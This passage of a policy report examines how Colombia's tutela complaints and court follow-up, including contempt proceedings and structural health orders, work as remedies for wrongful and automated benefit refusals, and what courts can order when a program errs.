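| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Health tutelas | 200 | 80 |
| Tutelas per 1,000 inhabitants | 2 | 0.8 |
| Tutelas per 1,000 consultations | 1 | 2 |

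People in District B seem less likely to complain if the analyst counts complaints per inhabitant, but more likely if the analyst counts them per consultation. Neither rate measures the problems of people who could not get a consultation.

The ministry also reports the age, sex, ethnic group, type of insurance and Sisbén group of the people whom health tutelas were meant to help. These figures are the closest available to a count of who complains, but they have the same limitation. If the poorest group made up 30% of these people, that share would be high if the group suffered 20% of the wrongful refusals, but low if it suffered 50%. The person a tutela was meant to help may also not be the one who filed it, as when the mother in Cartagena filed for her son.

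Registers that accept reports from witnesses can reach some people who would never go to a judge. Newhouse and colleagues describe Call It Out, an anonymous Australian register of racism against First Nations people. Its analyses covered 497 reports in the first year and 453 in the next. Nearly one in five reports during the campaign for the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous advisory body mentioned the referendum. Public events can change both what people experience and what they decide to report, and the register cannot separate the two effects.

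### Does free and informal filing reduce the bias?

The case for Colombia's tutela is that it removes several obstacles at once. Newhouse and colleagues note that Australia has nearly 300 official complaint bodies, so choosing the right one takes work. The tutela's simple filing rules spare people that work and should help poor people most, since they are least able to pay a lawyer.

But the rules help only people who already believe that something is wrong. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1,000 city residents and 1,000 rural residents, and 60% of the city residents but 20% of the rural residents realise the refusal was wrong.

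| Procedure | City residents who complain | Rural residents who complain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive: 10% and 2% of those who realise | 60 | 4 | 15 to 1 |
| Free, and equally easy for both: 30% and 30% | 180 | 60 | 3 to 1 |
| Free, but rural residents seldom know about it: 30% and 3% | 180 | 6 | 30 to 1 |

In the second row, free filing removes most of the bias, and the rest comes entirely from differences in who realises that the refusal was wrong. In the third row, free filing increases complaints from both groups but makes the bias worse, as Felstiner and colleagues feared. Colombia's high totals are consistent with either row.

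Help with filing could move the figures closer to those in the second row, but it reaches few people. The ombudsman's office supported 18,451 tutelas between January and August 2025, according to Sur. This was about 3% of the files that reached the Constitutional Court in those months, or nearly 9% of the health files if all the supported tutelas concerned health. Chatbots could reach many more people, though probably not those without a phone or a reliable connection.

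Researchers could find out which row is closer to the truth by starting from an agency's list of refusals instead of the court's list of complaints. They would draw refusals at random, check which were wrong, and ask the people affected whether they had noticed the error and what they had done about it. Comparing how often rich and poor people complain would take a large sample. If one wrongly refused person in 200 files a tutela, 2,000 confirmed errors would yield only about ten complainants, which is too few for that comparison. A much smaller sample would be enough to compare how many people in each group had noticed the error.

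## Follow-up records: what the remedies changed

When someone notices an error and wins a tutela, the ruling may help only that person. Whether it helps anyone else depends on what the judge orders and who checks compliance. Colombia's longest follow-up records concern health care and displaced people. Those cases did not involve AI, but their records are the best available guide to how agencies respond when a court orders them to change a whole system.

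### How far an order reaches

| Order | Whom it can help | Who must act | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief for one person | The claimant | The agency that the claimant sued | Fines and arrest for contempt, and possibly criminal charges |
| Inter comunis effect | People in the same situation who did not sue | Usually the same agency | Contempt in principle, but someone has to show who belongs to the group |
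| Recommendation or warning | Future applicants | The agency or ministry that the court names | Usually nothing, though repeating a violation after a warning can bring penalties |
| Publication of the ruling | People whose judges read it | Usually the judiciary's council | Further reminders from the court |
| Monitoring by another body | Others who deal with the same office | An outside body, such as the inspector general's office | That body can investigate officials |
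| Structural order | Everyone the policy affects | Ministries and regulators | Contempt proceedings against a minister, often after years of reports |

Contempt proceedings are meant to make officials obey, so judges normally drop them once the official complies. Before imposing a penalty, the judge must find that the official was personally at fault. The ten-day limit for resolving contempt does not apply to structural rulings that the Constitutional Court monitors itself.

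### Cases that close before anyone finds the cause

Colombian judges can close a tutela when they have nothing left to decide. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-478 de 2023* (2023) lists three such situations: the agency has voluntarily given the claimant everything they asked for, the harm has become irreversible, or a later event has made an order pointless. The judge can still discuss the merits, for example to prevent future violations.

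An agency can therefore end a case by correcting one record. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1,000 people the same benefit and five of them sue. The agency can pay those five for 0.5% of what it would cost to pay everyone, and the judge then has little reason to ask what went wrong. Officials may be acting in good faith, since correcting the claimant's file is also the quickest way to help.

Robodebt is a documented example of an agency settling one person's case without changing the practice she challenged, although she brought an ordinary lawsuit rather than a constitutional complaint. The agency cancelled the first woman's debt before the court could rule, but went on averaging other people's income. The case of the mother and son in Bogotá is a weaker example. A new survey made their request moot, but nobody established that the formula was wrong for other households.

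Before closing a case, a judge could ask the agency how many other people had received the same result. The agency might not know, but asking would at least put the issue on record.

### A waiting list in Pereira

The 2023 ruling concerned a 73-year-old woman with severe disabilities. She had registered for Colombia Mayor, a subsidy for poor older people, in the city of Pereira in 2022. The city told her in March 2023 that she was number 6,010 on the waiting list and that the national Department for Social Prosperity set the priorities. Her nephew filed a tutela on 11 April. The city did not respond, but the judge refused the claim two weeks later, partly because she had not proved that she lived alone and had dependants.

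In reply to a question from the Constitutional Court, the department said that the city was responsible for ranking applicants. The regulations support this, since they direct the city to consider age, poverty, disability and several other criteria, of which the date of registration is only one. The ruling does not describe any software behind the list, so it is evidence about remedies rather than about AI.

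In October the Court's staff phoned the nephew and learned that his aunt had died. The Court found that her death from a stroke was unrelated to the subsidy, and closed the case on 14 November 2023. But it warned the city not to turn vulnerable applicants away by denying responsibility, and told the Procuraduría, the inspector general's office, to monitor whether the city removed such barriers.

This meant the ruling could help other applicants. But the Court set no deadline, did not require the Procuraduría to report back, and did not order the city to reassess the people already on the list. That makes it hard to know whether the ranking improved. El Cronista notes that the order applies only to Pereira, though people elsewhere could cite the Court's reasoning.

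### Seventeen years of health care orders

In ruling T-760 of 2008, the Constitutional Court considered 22 health tutelas together and found common causes, such as unclear rules about what insurers had to cover. *Auto 2049 de 2025* (Corte Constitucional, 2025) reviews the 16 general orders the court gave in that ruling. Some required a single task, such as clearing a backlog of insurers' reimbursement claims. Others required lasting changes, such as equal benefits for people who pay contributions and people whose insurance the state subsidises.

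A special chamber of three judges has monitored the orders since 2009. It collects reports, holds hearings, consults volunteer experts, and rates compliance on a five-level scale. It stops monitoring an order once compliance reaches either of the top two levels.

Some things clearly improved. Both groups of patients now have the same benefit plan at every age, and doctors can use an online tool to prescribe services that insurers' basic funding does not cover. The Court has stopped monitoring three orders, which required the authorities to abolish two grounds for rejecting reimbursement claims, clear the backlog, and give new members a charter of their rights. Officials could finish each of these tasks, and the Court could check the result. The authorities have also acted fairly quickly on orders to write rules, including those that led to the AI guidelines after T-323/24 and the transparency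 directive after T-067/25.

The other 13 orders remain open, and the ratings have worsened since 2021:

| Rating of orders or parts of orders | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General non-compliance | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Low compliance | 42% | 10% | 45% |
| Medium compliance | 32% | 52% | 25% |
| High compliance | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| General compliance | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The figures for 2017 and 2021 do not add up to 100%, perhaps because the Court had not yet rated every part. The Court also gives a second set of percentages for 2025 that add up to about 106%, so the exact shares are unreliable. In both sets, however, about 60% of the orders are rated at low compliance or worse. The Court cautions that a lower rating does not in itself prove that patients are worse off. The ratings also do not show how the health system would have developed without the orders.

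The order most similar to a software repair required a register of the services that insurers refuse. The first report was due in February 2009, according to the Corte Constitucional's *Auto 1281 de 2025* (2025). Insurers report refusals, but the register omits services that they authorised and then failed to deliver on time. It also lacks the automatic alarm that the Court wants whenever an insurer refuses a covered service. Although the order was precise, the Court has rated compliance as low in all five assessments since 2015. In 2025 the health ministry issued rules for a new register with a 12-month transition period, which would miss the Court's deadline of 1 January 2026.

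The Corte Constitucional's *Auto de seguimiento a la sentencia T-760 de 2008* quotes one of the court's 2008 orders, which required the regulator to give children in both insurance groups the same benefits by 1 October 2009. If the regulator missed the deadline, the order would automatically extend the more generous plan to all of them.

In ruling T-025 of 2004, on people displaced by the armed conflict, the Court joined 108 tutela files and declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs", a formal finding that many authorities are violating the rights of a large group at once. The Court made no such declaration in its 2008 health ruling, but both rulings led to long monitoring by a special chamber. The stronger declaration did not end the displacement problem quickly, as the Court was still supervising the response 20 years later.

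### Why the Court had to repeat itself in 2026

The hardest health orders concern money. The state pays insurers a fixed sum for each member. In 2012 the Court ordered the government to bring the sum for subsidised members into line with the sum for contributors. It later set a minimum of 95% of the contributors' sum, based on the government's commitment. On 10 December 2025 it opened contempt proceedings because the government had not complied. Five days later, Minsalud's *Resolución number 002605 de 2025* (2025) ordered the increase to 95%.

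On 22 December the government declared an economic emergency, which would have allowed it to create temporary taxes without Congress. The first of the eight reasons it gave was the cost of obeying the Court. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-075 de 2026* (2026) struck down the declaration on 9 April because emergency powers are for sudden and unforeseeable events, and the government had known about this obligation for years. The Court reminded the government to comply through ordinary budgets and legislation.

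The threat of contempt may have led the ministry to issue its resolution, but only Congress could approve the money, and it had rejected or shelved two financing bills.

The government also disputed whether the Court had shown that the payments were too low. The health ministry complained that the Court had not specified what amount would be enough (Minsalud, 2025). The Court answered that its job was to check whether the ministry had obeyed, not to set the amount. Sur's opinion article *La incongruencia de la Corte Constitucional al declarar la insuficiencia* argues that the Court was inconsistent in calling the insurers' data poor but still concluding that the payments were insufficient. The objection is fair, because poor data cannot prove that payments are either insufficient or sufficient, but the ministry was supposed to demonstrate that they were sufficient.

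### When contempt works and when it fails

Contempt proceedings worked fairly well for one overdue payment. The Court had told the health minister to settle what the state still owed insurers for certain services in 2022, and to create a single method for calculating such payments. According to the Corte Constitucional's *Auto 1002 de 2025* (2025), the minister argued that the money could be released only by the finance ministry, which had mostly refused the health ministry's requests. The Court opened contempt proceedings in an order that reached the minister in January 2025. The finance ministry then scheduled four instalments, and insurers had received the full 819,667 million pesos by 16 May.

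The Court closed the contempt proceedings in July after confirming that the ministry had issued a new method, but left for later whether the method met its requirements. In December it still listed this part of the health orders under general non-compliance and described the funding as insufficient and late. That rating came from an assessment made before the payments, so it doesn't prove that the new method failed. Still, the case shows that contempt proceedings can end before anyone knows whether the underlying problem has been solved.

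Contempt is much less effective against an organisation that cannot carry out thousands of rulings. The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STP12671-2026* (2026) concerns a woman who ran the insurer Nueva EPS for the state from 18 August to 14 November 2025. By her own estimate, judges had sanctioned her in about 4,085 cases, or 46 a day, with fines of more than 6.5 billion pesos and thousands of days of arrest. Some of the courts replied that they had never sanctioned her or had already withdrawn the penalty. In an earlier case, a manager of another insurer, Coomeva, had accumulated 532 records totalling 2,724 days of arrest, or about seven and a half years.

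The Constitutional Court has held since 2008 that judges should not punish an official for contempt when the cause is structural and outside the official's control. In Coomeva's case it suspended the penalties for a year and ordered the insurer to present a recovery plan. The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *Aviso de enteramiento* (2026) announces a similar ruling of 25 June 2026, which lifted every contempt fine and arrest order against a regional manager of Nueva EPS. The insurer's administrator and the authorities had 60 days to present a plan for obeying the outstanding tutela rulings, starting with patients in serious and immediate danger.

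This approach is sensible, because arresting someone who lacks the money or staff to provide a treatment does not help the patient. But it also means that holding individuals in contempt works least well for the largest failures. An agency whose program wrongly refused thousands of people might argue that its officials could not process all the corrections. A judge should find that argument less convincing if changing one rule in the program would correct most of the refusals.

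### Remedies for thousands of automated decisions

A court that finds a fault in a program can cancel the program's decisions, send them back for review, or order a specific repair. Suppose a program correctly approves 70,000 applications for a benefit, correctly refuses 20,000 and wrongly refuses 10,000.

| Order | 10,000 people wrongly refused | 70,000 people correctly approved | 20,000 people correctly refused |
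|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel every decision | Wait for a new decision | Risk losing payments in the meantime | Wait for the same answer |
| Cancel refusals and pay everyone for now | Receive money at once | Keep their payments if the budget allows | Receive money that they may have to repay |
| Review refusals by hand | Receive money when an official reaches their file | Keep their payments | May have to send documents again |
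| Repair the program and rerun refusals | Receive money soon if the repair fixes the cause | Keep their payments | Receive the same answer again |

Cancelling every decision is the most dangerous remedy for a benefit. If a court had cancelled the whole Ingreso Solidario list during the pandemic, it could have interrupted payments to about three million households. Cancellation is usually safer for debts and fines, because even people who were correctly charged gain from it. Public funds then bear the cost, as with the Robodebt repayments to people who really had been overpaid.

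Reviewing all 30,000 refusals would take 50 working days if officials could check 600 a day. They could reach the people in greatest need sooner by starting with those who had lost all their income. But officials can make mistakes too, especially if they see the program's answer first, as Michigan's second batch of fraud findings suggests.

A specific repair does the least harm to people whose decisions were correct. In the case of Flor, the mother in Puerto Colombia, the department could have removed its filter on identity documents and run the selection again. This only works when someone has identified the cause, and there may be a second fault. The agency may also be slow, as Idaho was in replacing its Medicaid formula. A court could reduce the risk of delay by copying the fallback in the children's health order and requiring an agency that misses the deadline to treat the affected families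 as eligible until it finishes the repair.

Judges would also need a way to confirm that the repair had worked. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep a file on each AI system they use in official action, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. A judge could use this file to check whether a later update had undone a repair. Caputo also wants courts to defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards, partly because one evaluation can cover many decisions. Deference is riskier because an audit can miss most of the problems, as New York City's review of hiring software apparently did. Rerunning the old cases and checking a random sample by hand would be a useful safeguard.

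### Do courts favour people who sue over people who wait?

In the Pereira case, the Department for Social Prosperity objected that before giving the woman priority, the Court should bring everyone on the city's priority list into the case so that they could defend their places.

Moving successful claimants up the queue is a serious concern when the number of places is fixed. If Pereira admitted 100 people a month, the person at number 6,010 would wait about five years. One successful tutela would barely affect the others, but 600 would add six months to the wait of everyone who had not sued. The Nueva EPS ruling raises the same problem in health care. The plan that the Supreme Court ordered gives priority to patients in danger, but it covers only those with tutela rulings and leaves out equally sick patients who never sued.

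But this objection depends on the existing queue being fair. Pereira had not properly assessed the woman under its own criteria, which include poverty and disability, so moving her up might have corrected the order. Individual claims can also help people who did not sue. The 22 tutelas behind the 2008 health ruling led to equal benefit plans for patients nationwide.

Ordering Pereira to rank everyone again would have helped other neglected applicants without requiring each of them to sue. Some people would still have moved down the list, because re-ranking would not have added places.
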